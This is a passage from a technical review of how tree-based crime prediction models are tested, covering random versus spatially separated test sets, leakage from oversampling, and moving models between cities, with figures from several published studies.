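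Past counts predict risk best when each area has many crimes. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, an area that averages 40 crimes a month will record about 240 over six months, with a chance variation of around 6%. A small grid cell that averages half a burglary a month will record about three in the same period, with a variation of 58%, so its own history is a poor guide to its risk.

Data from neighbouring cells can help when a cell has few burglaries. If the eight surrounding cells have similar risks, the nine cells together record about 27 burglaries, and the variation falls to 19%. But if the middle cell contains the only bar in the neighbourhood, averaging it with the others can hide a real hotspot. A tree given both the cell's own count and a spatial lag can rely more on whichever predicts better.

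Long-run averages also react slowly to new events. If a burglary raises the risk next door for a few weeks, the neighbour's own history won't show it, but a spatial lag based on the past week will. Coordinates don't help, because they are the same before and after the burglary.

An area may have no crime history, for example because it is a new housing estate or because the police have lost its old records. The model can then use coordinates or lags to estimate crime there from nearby areas with records. The Hull study didn't test this case, since every area had its own history and the study reports no version of the model without it. In a new city with no crime records, lags can't be calculated and coordinates from the city the model was trained on are useless, so the forecast has to depend on inputs such as bars, housing and roads.

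## Random and spatially separated test sets compared

A model's score can differ considerably depending on where its test cells lie. A random split scatters the test cells among the training cells. Neighbouring places tend to have similar crime levels, so this split measures how well the model fills in a cell surrounded by known ones. A spatially separated split holds out whole blocks or districts, which measures how well the model predicts a part of the city it was not trained on.

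### What a random split lets through

On a square grid, each cell away from the edge has eight neighbours. If a developer holds out a random quarter of the cells for testing, each neighbour of a test cell has a 25% chance of being held out too, so a test cell away from the edge has six neighbours in training on average. The chance that all eight are held out is 0.25⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. In a city of 12,000 cells, every test cell would probably have at least one neighbour in training.

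Those neighbours can be worth a lot. Suppose every pair of nearby cells has a correlation of ρ in recorded crime, and a model predicts a test cell only from the counts in m neighbours. The best such prediction has

R² = mρ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With six neighbours and a correlation of 0.6, that gives 0.54, so the model explains over half of the variation between test cells without any data on bars, housing or roads. If the developer holds out a whole district instead, most test cells have no training neighbours, and the same model can do little better than predicting the city's average.

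A tree ensemble can use neighbouring cells in this way without any input that describes them, as long as it has map coordinates or census figures that change slowly from one street to the next. For the same reason, a random split can also hide overfitting. If one burglar worked a few blocks for a month, the spree raises the counts in both training and test cells, so a model that learns it scores better on a random split.

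### HunchLab's folds and its final test

HunchLab's developers held out a quarter of their sample at a time, so the 1 in 65,000 figure applies if they assigned whole cells to the four folds at random. Whether they did is unclear from the public accounts. Upturn describes four folds of a million rows each, and Azavea told the New York police only that it held back a portion of the examples in each run.

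If the developers assigned individual rows at random, the overlap was even greater. Four million rows over Lincoln's 12,000 cells is about 333 rows per cell, each for a different hour. About 250 of each cell's rows would be in the training set and the rest in the test fold. The test rows would then have nearly the same past-year count as training rows from the same cell, and exactly the same distance to the nearest bar.

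How rows are assigned to folds matters because the developers used the folds to choose the number of trees. If the later trees only memorise individual cells, they still lower the held-out error under random assignment, because the same cells appear in both the training and held-out rows. Cross-validation therefore keeps them. If whole districts were held out, those trees would not reduce the error and might increase it, so cross-validation would select fewer trees.

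The final test on the most recent 28 days offers some protection against undetected overfitting. All its rows are later than the training rows, so a model gains nothing from memorising a burst of burglaries that ended before the test began. The comparison with six simple baselines also helps, because a ranking by past counts would probably beat a badly overfitted model.

But the 28-day test uses the same cells as the training data, so it cannot show how the model would do in an unfamiliar district. It also cannot reveal a recording error that persists through both periods, such as incidents assigned to a default address.

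The test is also short, at 28 days. A city with 6,000 burglaries in three years has about 153 in that time, so a measured hit rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Over the 90 days that Azavea described to the New York police, the margin would be about 4 points. In a demonstration for the same force, Azavea (2016) showed a test period of several months alongside three years of training examples.

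### Blocks, districts and buffers

Roberts and colleagues set out the general method for ecologists in *Cross-Validation Strategies for Data with Temporal, Spatial, Hierarchical, or Phylogenetic Structure* (2017). Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *Spatial cross-validation for GeoAI*, a handbook chapter that draws on that work, describe four ways to separate test places from training places:

- **Grid blocks.** The analyst lays a coarse grid over the map and holds out one large block at a time.
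- **Clusters.** A program groups places by their coordinates into compact clusters, then holds out each cluster in turn.
- **Named districts.** The analyst holds out one police district, borough or community at a time. The results are easy to explain to officials, who know the names.
- **Buffers.** The analyst tests one place at a time and drops every place within a set distance of it from training. A variant tests all the places inside a small disc and puts the buffer around the disc.

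When the test set is a block of cells, those on its edge still touch training cells. In a block of 20 by 20 cells, 76 of the 400 cells lie on the edge, so about 19% of the test cells touch a training cell. Adding a buffer around the block removes that contact.

Placing a buffer around each test cell removes little training data but requires a great deal of computing. With 500-foot cells and a buffer of six cells in each direction, each test removes 168 neighbours from training, or 1.4% of Lincoln's cells. Testing every cell this way would mean training 12,000 models. Sun and colleagues say that no single rule determines the size of a block or buffer, and advise considering how far apart places can be and still resemble each other, as well as what is already known about the subject.

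Each cell in a crime table usually appears in many rows. If an analyst has 36 monthly rows per cell and splits them at random, each cell will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets. A spatially separated split has to keep all the rows of a cell, and all the cells of a district, in the same set.

If an analyst leaves a district out of training but still gives the model that district's recorded crime from the previous year as an input, the test shows how well the model predicts crime in an unseen district that has past records. To test predictions for a new estate with no crime history, the analyst would have to remove the past counts too.

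### A Chicago forest under five splits

Crime studies that run both kinds of split on the same model seem to be rare. Sun and colleagues provide one for a random forest, using domestic violence in Chicago from the end of 2018 to the start of 2020. The forest had 80 trees and predicted the rate in 2,146 census block groups from 19 social and demographic inputs. Its settings stayed the same throughout, so that only the split varied:

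| How they held out test places | R² | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in ten folds | 0.595 | 8.94 |
| By community | 0.567 | 9.25 |
| By block of a 3 × 3 grid | 0.564 | 9.28 |
| Singly, with a buffer | 0.547 | 9.46 |
| By compact cluster, ten in all | 0.544 | 9.49 |

The error was only 3% to 6% higher on all four spatially separated splits than on the random one. Judging by these figures, predicting the city's average for every block group would give an error of about 14. The forest had clearly learned relations that held in parts of Chicago it was not trained on.

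The gap does not consistently grow with the degree of separation. The 96 communities average about 22 block groups each, so many test places still bordered training ones. The grid blocks were far larger, yet the two scores are almost the same. Sun and colleagues report one score per method without a range, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

A different model could show a wider gap, because this forest's inputs included neither coordinates nor past crime, which limited how closely it could fit a particular neighbourhood. In the chapter's other example, a deep neural network predicted obesity in New York's census tracts. Its R² fell from 0.87 under a random split to 0.66 when the test held out whole boroughs, and its error rose by 61%. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger spatial autocorrelation explains the larger fall. But the two examples also differ in city, model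 and outcome, and holding out a borough removes much more training data than holding out a tenth of the tracts, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### New places and a new year in New York

Testing on later data can also make a model look more accurate than it is, if the places stay the same. Kadar and Pletikosa (2018), in *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction*, tested tree ensembles on yearly recorded crime in 2,154 New York census tracts. In one test they trained on 80% of the tracts and predicted crime in the other 20%, repeating this until every tract had been in the test set. In the other they trained on all the tracts in 2014 and predicted crime in the same tracts in 2015. The table gives R² for all crime types together. "All inputs" means the census figures plus data on Foursquare venues and visits, subway use and taxi rides.

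| Model and inputs | Held-out tracts, 2015 | Same tracts a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, census only | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Gradient boosting, census only | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Random forest, all inputs | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting, all inputs | 0.65 | 0.87 |

With all inputs, gradient boosting had an R² of 0.87 in familiar tracts and 0.65 in held-out ones. Between familiar and held-out tracts, its R² fell from 0.51 to 0.29 for burglary and from 0.33 to 0.16 for vehicle theft.

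In the census-only rows, the forest's advantage over boosting depends on the test. The forest beat boosting by a wide margin in the same tracts a year later, but the two were about equal in held-out tracts. This is probably because a tract's census figures hardly change in a year, so deep trees can use them to identify the tract and repeat its 2014 count. Kadar and Pletikosa limited the boosted trees to at most four levels, which makes it harder to single out one tract.

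Repeating last year's count is a good way to forecast crime in the same tract, but a forest that does this hasn't necessarily learned how poverty or housing relates to crime. Kadar and Pletikosa's baselines used census figures and venue counts but not each tract's own 2014 crime count, so the table doesn't show how much the ensembles added to a forecast that simply repeats that count.

The scores for held-out tracts may still be somewhat too high if the 20% samples were random, which the paper does not specify. With random samples, a held-out tract with six neighbours would have at least one of them in the training set in all but about one in 15,600 cases. However, the samples may not have been random, because the census-only forest's R² had a standard deviation of 0.19 across them, which is surprisingly high for random samples of about 430 tracts. The samples may instead have followed the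 order of the file, which could have kept tracts from the same borough together.

### Leaks that happen before the split

A spatially separated test set does not help if the inputs already contain information about the test outcomes. Kadar and Pletikosa built their venue data by searching Foursquare around every recorded incident from both years, so a tract with crime on many blocks got more searches than one with crime on few. The venue counts, in test tracts as well as training tracts, may therefore partly reflect the crime the model was supposed to predict. Searching from evenly spaced points would have avoided the problem.

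Oversampling is a more common source of leaks. To balance the classes, an analyst may copy the rare "crime" rows before training. Suppose the program makes 50 identical versions of each crime row and then holds out a random quarter of the table. Every crime row in the test set will almost certainly have an identical copy in the training set, so the model is tested on crime rows it was trained on.

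SMOTE, a popular oversampling method, makes synthetic rows instead of copies. It picks a row from the rare class, finds a similar row in the same class, and creates a new one on the line between them. If one cell is 80 metres from a bar and has six past burglaries, and another is 120 metres away and has four, SMOTE might create a "crime" row with five burglaries at 100 metres. If the analyst does this before splitting the data, the synthetic row may go into the test set while the two rows that produced it stay in the training set.

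Hossain, Abtahee and colleagues (2020), in *Crime Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Data*, report a striking improvement from resampling. They used 878,049 records from San Francisco to predict the type of a crime from its time and place, and held out 25% for testing. The accuracy rose in stages:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest, 39 crime types | 31.7% |
| Types merged into "frequent" and "rare" | 68.0% |
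| Random forest after SMOTE | 73.9% |
| Random forest after random undersampling | 99.2% |

The first jump came largely from making the task easier. Hossain and colleagues do not report whether they resampled before or after the split, so the SMOTE result may include a leak. The synthetic rows are also questionable because they numbered street addresses alphabetically, so a row "between" two addresses could carry the number of an unrelated street on the other side of the city.

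The 99.2% looks like the score of a random forest on its own training rows. Each row is in the samples of about 63% of the trees, and fully grown trees normally reproduce the labels of rows they were trained on. If the other 37% of trees choose between two classes at random, the average vote for the correct class is 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. The forest would then classify nearly every row correctly, with a log loss (the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct class) of about 0.20. Hossain and colleagues report 0.17. This evidence is circumstantial, but they could have tested on training rows if they drew the balanced training set from all the records, including the test rows. Copied rows cannot explain the 99.2%, because undersampling only removes rows.

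The remedy is to split the data first and resample only the training part. The test set then keeps the real proportion of crime rows, so its score applies to the conditions a police force would face. An analyst who uses cross-validation to choose settings needs to follow the same order inside each fold.

### Random splits in current research

Researchers still publish crime results based on random splits alone. In *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to predict 14 indicators of crime, income, health and travel in six US metropolitan areas. The inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model produces to summarise an image. For each test, they randomly assigned 80% of the areas to training and 20% to testing. With the best embeddings, LightGBM reached an R² of 0.48 for violent crime and 0.37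 for petty crime.

Satellite summaries of adjacent block groups are likely to be similar, so training on a test block group's neighbours could have raised these scores. Gong and colleagues also ran the test separately for each city, training and testing each model within that city. The results therefore show that the same kind of input is useful in several cities, but not that a fitted model works in places outside its training data.

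The crime data come from six city police departments, but the study covers whole metropolitan areas, and its summary table has crime values for nearly as many rows as it has commuting figures. If suburbs outside those departments' territory were recorded as having zero crime, a model could score well by distinguishing the city from its suburbs. A random split would not reveal this, because both kinds of area would be in the training and test sets. Holding out part of each city and its suburbs might not reveal it either. Scoring the model only on areas that the six departments police would check for this problem.

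Teaching materials already cover spatially separated test sets. Lassiter's March 2026 lecture includes leave-one-group-out testing, which holds out one neighbourhood at a time, and Steif's textbook chapter *Geospatial Risk Modeling* applies spatial testing to burglary in Chicago.

### When a random split is the right test

Spatially separated test sets are not necessarily stricter and better than random ones. According to *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2023), researchers disagree about whether either random or spatial cross-validation is suitable for evaluating maps. Much of the disagreement is about what the finished model will be used for.

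Suppose a police force has lost last year's records for 5% of its cells, scattered over the city, and wants a model to estimate them. Each missing cell has known neighbours, and the model should use them. A random split imitates this situation. Sun and colleagues prefer it for such gap-filling, and in their Chicago example the R² of 0.595 would be the relevant figure. Scores from spatially separated test sets would understate how well the forest could estimate the missing records.

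Spatial splits can also be too pessimistic because they may remove a kind of place from the training data altogether. If an analyst holds out the city centre, the training data may contain no cell with more than a dozen bars. Trees do not extrapolate, so the model will probably predict too little crime in the centre. But a force that uses the model in its own city will always have the centre in its training data, so it will not face the problem that lowered the test score.

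A model may also score poorly in a held-out district because residents there report a different share of crimes. Suppose residents report 28% of crimes in the training districts and 13% in the test district. A model that correctly estimates equal crime in the two areas will predict more than twice as many recorded crimes as the test district shows. The spatially separated test counts this as a large error, even though the districts differ in reporting and not in the amount of crime.

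A spatially separated test set can still be too lenient for some uses. The districts of a city share a police force, recording rules and often software, so a model that passes a test on a held-out district may fail in another city, where these differ.

### Matching the split to the intended use

The test places should stand in the same relation to the training data as the places where the force will use the model. For common uses, this gives:

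| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Fill gaps scattered over a known city | Random cells, with all the rows of each cell |
| Fill in a district that sent no data | Whole districts |
| Forecast next month in the same cells | The latest months |
| Forecast for a new estate | Whole areas and the latest months, with no local past counts |
| Use the model in another city | Whole cities |

The distance between test and training places matters as well as the type of area. If the new estate lies two kilometres from the nearest cell with records, a random split makes the test too easy, because the test cells are only about 150 metres from training cells. Holding out half the city may put them five kilometres or more away, which makes the test too hard. Linnenbrink and colleagues' method, nearest neighbour distance matching, chooses folds in which these distances resemble those the model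 will face in use. An analyst without that software can approximate this by excluding training cells within two kilometres of each test area.

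## Experiments that move a model to another city

A police force with few records of its own may want to use a model trained on another city's crime data. The two cities can differ in the range and scale of the model's inputs and in how those inputs relate to crime. Each of these three differences causes a separate problem for trees.

### Range, scale and relation

A decision tree gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last threshold. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that a random forest uses the midpoints between training samples as candidate thresholds. Suppose the training city has four cells with 2, 6, 10 and 12 bars, and these cells have 2, 4, 6 and 7 burglaries a year, respectively. The possible thresholds are then 4, 8 and 11 bars, and a fully grown tree has one leaf for everything above 11. In the new city, the tree forecasts 7 burglaries a year both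 for a cell with 13 bars and for one with 40. A straight line through the same four training cells (1 + 0.5 × bars) would forecast 7.5 and 21.

Adding more trees does not help a random forest forecast outcomes beyond those it was trained on. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's forecast is a weighted average of the outcomes in its training data, so it always stays within their range. The paper's example is a forecast of corn yields in years hotter and drier than any in the training data. Boosting adds up corrections instead of averaging, so its forecasts can go slightly outside the range, but they also stop changing once a feature passes the last threshold in the trees.

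For patrol planning, tied forecasts do more harm than low ones. If 50 cells in the new city's centre each have more than 11 bars and the other inputs are similar, the model can't rank them, even though patrols may matter most there.

Some hybrid methods can extrapolate. A regression-enhanced forest fits a linear regression first, then uses trees to predict the regression's errors. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses trees to set the parameters of a forecasting formula, which can then produce values outside the training range. Such methods assume that the formula still holds where there are no data. If burglary levels off at 15 bars, the line's forecast of 21 could be further from the truth than the tree's forecast of 7.

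A threshold learned in one city can be useless in another where the feature has a different scale, even if its relation to crime is the same. Suppose population density in one city ranges from 0 to 20,000 residents per square kilometre, and a tree learns that crime is more common above 8,000. In a town where density ranges from 0 to 4,000, every cell falls below that threshold. Min-max normalization replaces each value with its position between the city's own minimum and maximum. The threshold becomes 0.4, which in the town means 1,600 residents per square kilometre. This works if crime depends on a place's density relative to the rest of its city, but not if it depends on the actual number of people.

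Min-max normalization is also sensitive to outliers. If the highest past count in a city is 20, a cell with 6 past thefts gets a value of 0.3. If the mapping software then assigns 400 unmatched thefts to an empty cell, the same 6 thefts get a value of 0.015.

The relation itself may also differ between the cities, and neither extrapolation nor rescaling can correct for that. Suppose half the cells in each city mix homes with shops and offices, and the share of cells with a burglary in a given week is as follows:

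| | Mixed-use cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| City A | 10% | 20% |
| City B | 20% | 10% |

A tree trained in city A on this one input has an AUC of 0.60 there and 0.40 in city B, which is worse than guessing. When equal amounts of data from both cities are pooled, the rate is 15% in each column, so a tree trained on them learns nothing and has an AUC of 0.50. A tree trained only in city B would score 0.60 there. The pooled tree's lower score is an example of negative transfer, in which adding data from elsewhere makes a model worse than one trained on local data alone. A tree can avoid this by splitting the data by city first, but only if some input distinguishes the cities.

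### Toronto and Vancouver models in Halifax

Bappee, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the impact of cross-domain learning on crime prediction*, tested moving a model between Canadian cities. The target was Halifax, Nova Scotia, with about 400,000 residents and 599 census areas. Each row of data covered one area, month, day of the week and three-hour period, such as Fridays in March from 9 pm to midnight. They trained on records from 2014 and tested on Halifax in 2015, where 17,744 rows had a crime and 384,112 did not. They balanced the classes in the training data by discarding "no crime" rows.

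They trained six versions of each model and repeated the experiment with Halifax training data from four different seasons. The results for the first season, with AUC as a percentage, were:

| Training data | Inputs | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax | Time, crime history, census, venues, check-ins, streetlights | 69.25 | 69.69 |
| Toronto | The same without streetlights | 65.17 | 64.34 |
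| Vancouver | Time, crime history, census | 63.17 | 63.18 |
| Toronto and Halifax | As for Toronto | 70.25 | 69.55 |
| Vancouver and Halifax | As for Vancouver | 70.05 | 70.00 |
| All three | As for Vancouver | 70.10 | 69.69 |

The inputs differ because Toronto and Vancouver had no streetlight data and Vancouver had no data from Foursquare, the source of the venues and check-ins. Only models with the same inputs can therefore be compared cleanly. Adding local records from Halifax to Toronto's raised the AUC of gradient boosting by 5.1 points, and adding them to Vancouver's raised it by 6.9.

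The evidence that Toronto's records helped Halifax is weaker. Gradient boosting scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher with both cities' data than with Halifax data alone in all four seasons. But the Halifax-only model also had streetlight data, so the two models differed in more than their training records. Adding Toronto's data lowered the random forest's AUC by about a tenth of a point in every season. In the first season, the best boosted model with data from both cities scored 0.6 points higher than a random forest trained only on Halifax.

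Bappee and colleagues compared the cities' inputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence between Toronto and Halifax was 0.15 for population density but 1.57 for the share of commuters who use public transport. A split on transit use learned from Toronto data may therefore put most of Halifax on one side.

TrAdaBoost is a form of boosting designed for transfer. It lowers the weight of rows from the source city that the model misclassifies, on the assumption that they do not apply to the target city, and raises the weight of misclassified rows from the target city. With data from Toronto and Halifax, it had an AUC of 65.46%, almost five points below ordinary gradient boosting on the same data and barely above gradient boosting without any Halifax records. With data from Vancouver and Halifax, its AUC was 65.17%.

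Bappee and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to poor-quality source data and negative transfer. Another possible cause is that TrAdaBoost reweights the Halifax rows much as AdaBoost does, so the unpredictable ones would keep gaining weight.

The study does not compare its six models with a ranking of areas by past crime counts, so it does not show whether any of them would beat that ranking. The models' inputs include the frequency and density of past crime in each area, so a police force apparently needs its own crime records even to use the model trained only on Toronto. It could use the same records to rank the areas.

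### Four English areas

*Urban Crime Risk Prediction Using Point of Interest Data* (Cichosz, 2020) tested models moved between Manchester, Liverpool, Wakefield and the Bournemouth area, and they lost little predictive performance in most of the moves. The inputs were counts of 97 kinds of place, such as bus stops, pubs and supermarkets, in cells 300 metres wide. The counts came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and the inputs did not include coordinates or past crime. A cell was high-risk if its crime count over three years was in the top quarter for its own area, so a model moved to a new area only had to rank the cells, not predict how much crime the area had.

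For burglary, the random forests had these AUCs:

| Trained in | Tested in Manchester | Liverpool | Bournemouth | Wakefield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Liverpool | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Bournemouth | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Wakefield | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The 72 tests covered six crime types for each of twelve moves between areas. Compared with the target area's own model, the imported model lost at most 0.05 in 44 tests, between 0.06 and 0.10 in 20, and more than 0.10 in eight, all in Manchester. The table shows small losses in Bournemouth (0.02 to 0.05) and Wakefield (up to 0.03), although according to the text, imported models were as good as local ones in both areas.

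The losses may be smaller than they look, because Cichosz gives two sets of home scores that disagree. Both should be the cross-validated AUC of the same forests with all 97 inputs. Averaged over the six crime types, they compare with the imported models as follows:

| Tested in | Imported models | Home score in the transfer results | Home score in the input-selection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
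| Liverpool | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bournemouth | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Wakefield | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the lower home scores, the average loss is about 0.02 in Manchester, 0.01 in Liverpool and nothing in the other two areas, which agrees with the text. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The data and code are public, so someone could rerun the forests to settle the matter.

Both sets of home scores also come from random splits, so most of a local model's test cells were next to cells it was trained on, while none of an imported model's were. This favours the local model and exaggerates the accuracy lost by moving a model. The effect is probably modest, since Sun and colleagues' Chicago forest, which also did not use coordinates or past crime as inputs, lost little accuracy on spatially separated splits. Scoring the local models on held-out districts of each area would have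 made the comparison fairer.

Wakefield was easy to predict for every model. It has 4,035 cells, against Manchester's 1,460, and the lowest crime density of the four districts. Many of its cells are probably mostly fields, which almost any model can rank below a town centre. Manchester is dense throughout, so a model has to distinguish between busy cells. The forest trained on Wakefield had the lowest AUC in Manchester for four of the six crime types, possibly because feature values in Manchester's centre lie beyond the forest's last split thresholds.

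The English and Canadian results are more alike than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Gradient boosting trained only on Toronto or Vancouver lost 0.04 to 0.06 of AUC in Halifax, about the same as the typical loss between English areas when measured against the higher home scores. The English moves were also easier in some respects, because the four areas share national recording rules and the public data place offences on the map in the same way everywhere.

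### Why relations differ between cities

In *Socio-economic, built environment, and mobility conditions associated with crime*, De Nadai, Xu and colleagues (2020) fitted the same kind of regression separately in Bogotá, Boston, Los Angeles and Chicago and compared the coefficients. They did not move a model from one city to another. The units were small census areas, and the inputs described each area and its surroundings within half a mile. The regression also allowed for spatial autocorrelation.

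Some coefficients changed sign from one city to another. Areas with a greater mix of land uses had less crime in Bogotá and Los Angeles but more in Boston. A wide range of building ages went with less crime in Boston and Los Angeles but more in Bogotá. High-crime areas tended to be poor in Boston and Los Angeles, but in Bogotá they tended to be better off. (The Chicago data lacked mobile-phone movements, so it is not part of these comparisons.)

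The strength of the relations varied too. Four basic inputs (the numbers of residents, nightlife venues, shopping venues and food venues) explained 54% of the variation in crime in Bogotá, 21% in Boston, 18% in Los Angeles and 9% in Chicago. A tree that relied on these inputs in Bogotá would get much less information about crime from them in Chicago, even if every coefficient kept its sign.

A change of sign between cities does not prove that shops deter burglars in one and attract them in the other. De Nadai and colleagues suggest that under-reporting might explain some of the Bogotá results. If residents of poor districts report a smaller share of crimes, rich districts will look more dangerous in the records. The survey behind the Bogotá simulation gives this explanation only limited support, since the district with the lowest reporting rate, Usaquén, is among the city's richest.

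Correlation between the inputs is another possible cause of the differences between cities. Walkable areas are densely populated in Boston and Los Angeles, but sparsely populated and well off in Bogotá. A regression can't cleanly separate the effects of two inputs that rise and fall together, so it may attribute an effect to one of them in Boston and to the other in Bogotá. However, the differences remained in models with fewer inputs.

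Trees can also rely on a proxy, as in the earlier example where building age stood in for a busy station. If crime in both Boston and Bogotá depends on population density, a tree trained in Boston may split on walkability instead because the two are correlated there. In Bogotá, that split would rank walkable but sparsely populated areas too high.

De Nadai and colleagues conclude that no single model fits every city, but their results do not rule out moving a model successfully between similar cities. Some inputs had a similar relationship to crime in every city they studied, and a model that depends mainly on those inputs could still rank most places correctly.

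### Training on several cities at once

A police force with only a few local records can add them to records from other cities and train one model on all of them. Murakami, Kajita and Kajita (2022), in *Spatial regression-based transfer learning for prediction problems*, tested this with monthly counts of larceny, robbery and burglary. They gave the models only one month of records from San Francisco, which has 196 districts, and twelve months from Chicago, Denver and Boston. The models forecast San Francisco's next month, and the test was repeated for each month of 2018. They also ran the test with Chicago as the target.

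Boosted trees trained on all four cities were only about as accurate as boosted trees trained on a single month of local data. The four-city model found San Francisco's hotspot in the northeast but predicted too little variation across the rest of the map, and its forecasts were too high in the quieter districts.

The researchers' remedy has three steps:

1. In each city separately, fit a spatial regression to the crime counts. This gives every district a local estimate based on census data and on crime in the districts around it.
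2. Add this estimate to the table as an extra input.
3. Train the boosted trees on all the cities together.

The trees can then learn from four cities how much weight to give a local estimate, while each city keeps its own hotspot map. This method tended to have lower errors than the alternatives in San Francisco and Chicago, and it restored the contrast between the northeast and the rest of San Francisco.

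Part of the improvement may come from local crime records. The ordinary pooled trees used only education, income, night-time population and coordinates, so they had no direct information about the previous month's crime in each district. The extra input supplied that information in smoothed form. Murakami and colleagues did not test whether each district's own crime count from the previous month would have worked as well.

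Scaling might also have contributed to the flat map. The method rescales the inputs to a common mean and spread. If the researchers did this within each city and included the coordinates, the northeast of San Francisco would have had much the same coordinates as the northeast of Chicago. This would have made it hard for the trees to separate one city's hotspots from the other's.

Their test on land prices, which used no crime data, had a similar result. Pooled boosted trees trained on all the prices from the Tokyo region and 50 from the Osaka region missed the expensive centre of Osaka. They hardly improved with 1,000 Osaka prices.

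Pooling data from different places can also make predictions worse. *Cross-Semantic Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) used data on 211 communities in New Jersey to help predict crime in 40 communities in Washington State. In each of 100 repetitions, 32 of the Washington communities were available for training. Two established transfer methods, TransLasso and TransGLM, had larger errors than a lasso (a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero) trained on Washington alone, despite having more than seven times as much data. The paper attributes this to coefficients of similar size belonging to different inputs in the two states. Neither method uses trees, but a tree that splits on New Jersey's strongest inputs would face the same mismatch.

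### Moves within one city

Murakami and colleagues also ran a test within Chicago, assuming that robbery counts were available for only 50 or 400 of the city's 796 districts. They chose the districts at random and repeated the forecast 200 times for each number. With 400 known districts, their method had the lowest median error. With 50, its errors varied more than those of the ordinary pooled trees, because 50 scattered districts are too few for a reliable local map. The models trained only on Chicago were less stable than the pooled ones, so records from other cities helped when local data were scarce.

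Because the districts were chosen at random, this experiment tests how well a model fills gaps in the data. With 400 known districts, about half of an unknown district's neighbours had data on average, compared with one in 16 when only 50 were known. A force that lacked data for the whole South Side would face a harder problem. Sun and colleagues' test is closer to that case because it held out entire Chicago communities. Error rose slightly, which suggests that a city's districts have a good deal in common.

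A stricter test would train a model in one district and apply it in another, then swap the two, as Cichosz did with the English areas. Moving a model should be easier between districts than between cities because the districts share a police force and recording rules, but differences in victims' reporting, like those between Bogotá's districts, could still distort the forecasts.

### Cross-city methods since 2025

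Recent studies of several cities mostly use neural networks, and not all of them test moving a model from one city to another. In *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks*, Karimova, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model on New York and Chicago together. The two datasets label crimes differently ("larceny" in one, "theft" in the other), so the researchers used Wikipedia to build a graph of related crime terms. A second neural network turns each term's position in the graph into settings for the forecasting model, so similar crimes get similar settings.

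The model forecast daily counts in cells three kilometres wide. Its mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and recorded counts, was 0.44 for burglary in New York and 0.54 for theft in Chicago. UrbanGPT, a language model adapted for forecasts about cities, had errors of 0.47 and 0.55, and most of the other neural models in the comparison had larger errors.

These numbers do not show whether the model beats a simple local forecast. New York had 31,799 burglaries in two years, or about 44 a day. Its land area would fill about 87 such cells, so each cell averaged about half a burglary a day. If the researchers scored every cell, a forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of about 0.50, lower than several of the neural models in the comparison. If they scored only cells with crime, its error would be much higher. The paper has no past-count baseline and no version of the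 model trained on one city, so the benefit of the second city is unknown. Karimova and colleagues leave forecasts for cities outside the training data to future work.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoRAX*, moved descriptions of places between countries instead of crime models. They started with AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises satellite data for any location as a list of numbers. MoRAX adjusts those numbers according to how people travel between areas. One version needs travel data for the target city, while another estimates the adjustment from satellite data and distances. The researchers trained MoRAX in some cities and applied it unchanged in others, then fitted a simple linear model to the target city's own crime data. The R² for crime was:

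| Place descriptions | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data only | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| MoRAX from five Chinese cities, with local travel data | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| MoRAX from the other US city, with local travel data | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| MoRAX from five Chinese cities, no travel data | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| MoRAX from the other US city, no travel data | 0.35 | 0.45 |

MoRAX clearly beat the first row's local model, which used only satellite data. Some of the gain in the second and third rows may come from travel data, which the local model did not use. The last two rows are better evidence of transfer because those versions used no travel data from the target city.

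Training on five Chinese cities usually worked better than training on one American city. The exception was Chicago without travel data, where training on New York worked better. Wen and colleagues think that variety among the training cities may matter more than closeness to the target city. But the amount of data could also explain the difference, since the comparison is between five cities and one.

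Because the last step uses local crime data, MoRAX does not test whether the relation between places and crime carries over from China to Chicago. A police force would need crime records for many of its areas to use the method. Wen and colleagues did not include past crime counts in the comparison, so their results don't show whether the place descriptions add anything to those counts.

Wang, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities*, trained the same neural network design separately in eight cities. With 5% of cells flagged, the networks caught between 15% of burglary cells, in Minneapolis, and nearly 100%, in San Francisco. The study area was a rectangle around each city, and almost all of San Francisco's burglaries fell in 5% of its rectangle, which suggests that most of the rectangle was empty. The hit rate in one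 city is therefore a poor predictor of the same design's hit rate in another.

The best number of cells to flag also varied by city. Wang and colleagues found that the best balance between hits and false alarms came from flagging 2.3 times the recent daily average number of cells with burglaries in Wuhan, 2.7 times in Chicago and 3.4 times in Los Angeles. A police force that imports a model would have to choose its own cut-off.

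*Dynamic Transfer Learning with Co-occurrence-guided Multi-source Fusion* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) transfers information between types of crime within one Chinese city rather than from one city to another.

### Finding places unlike the training data

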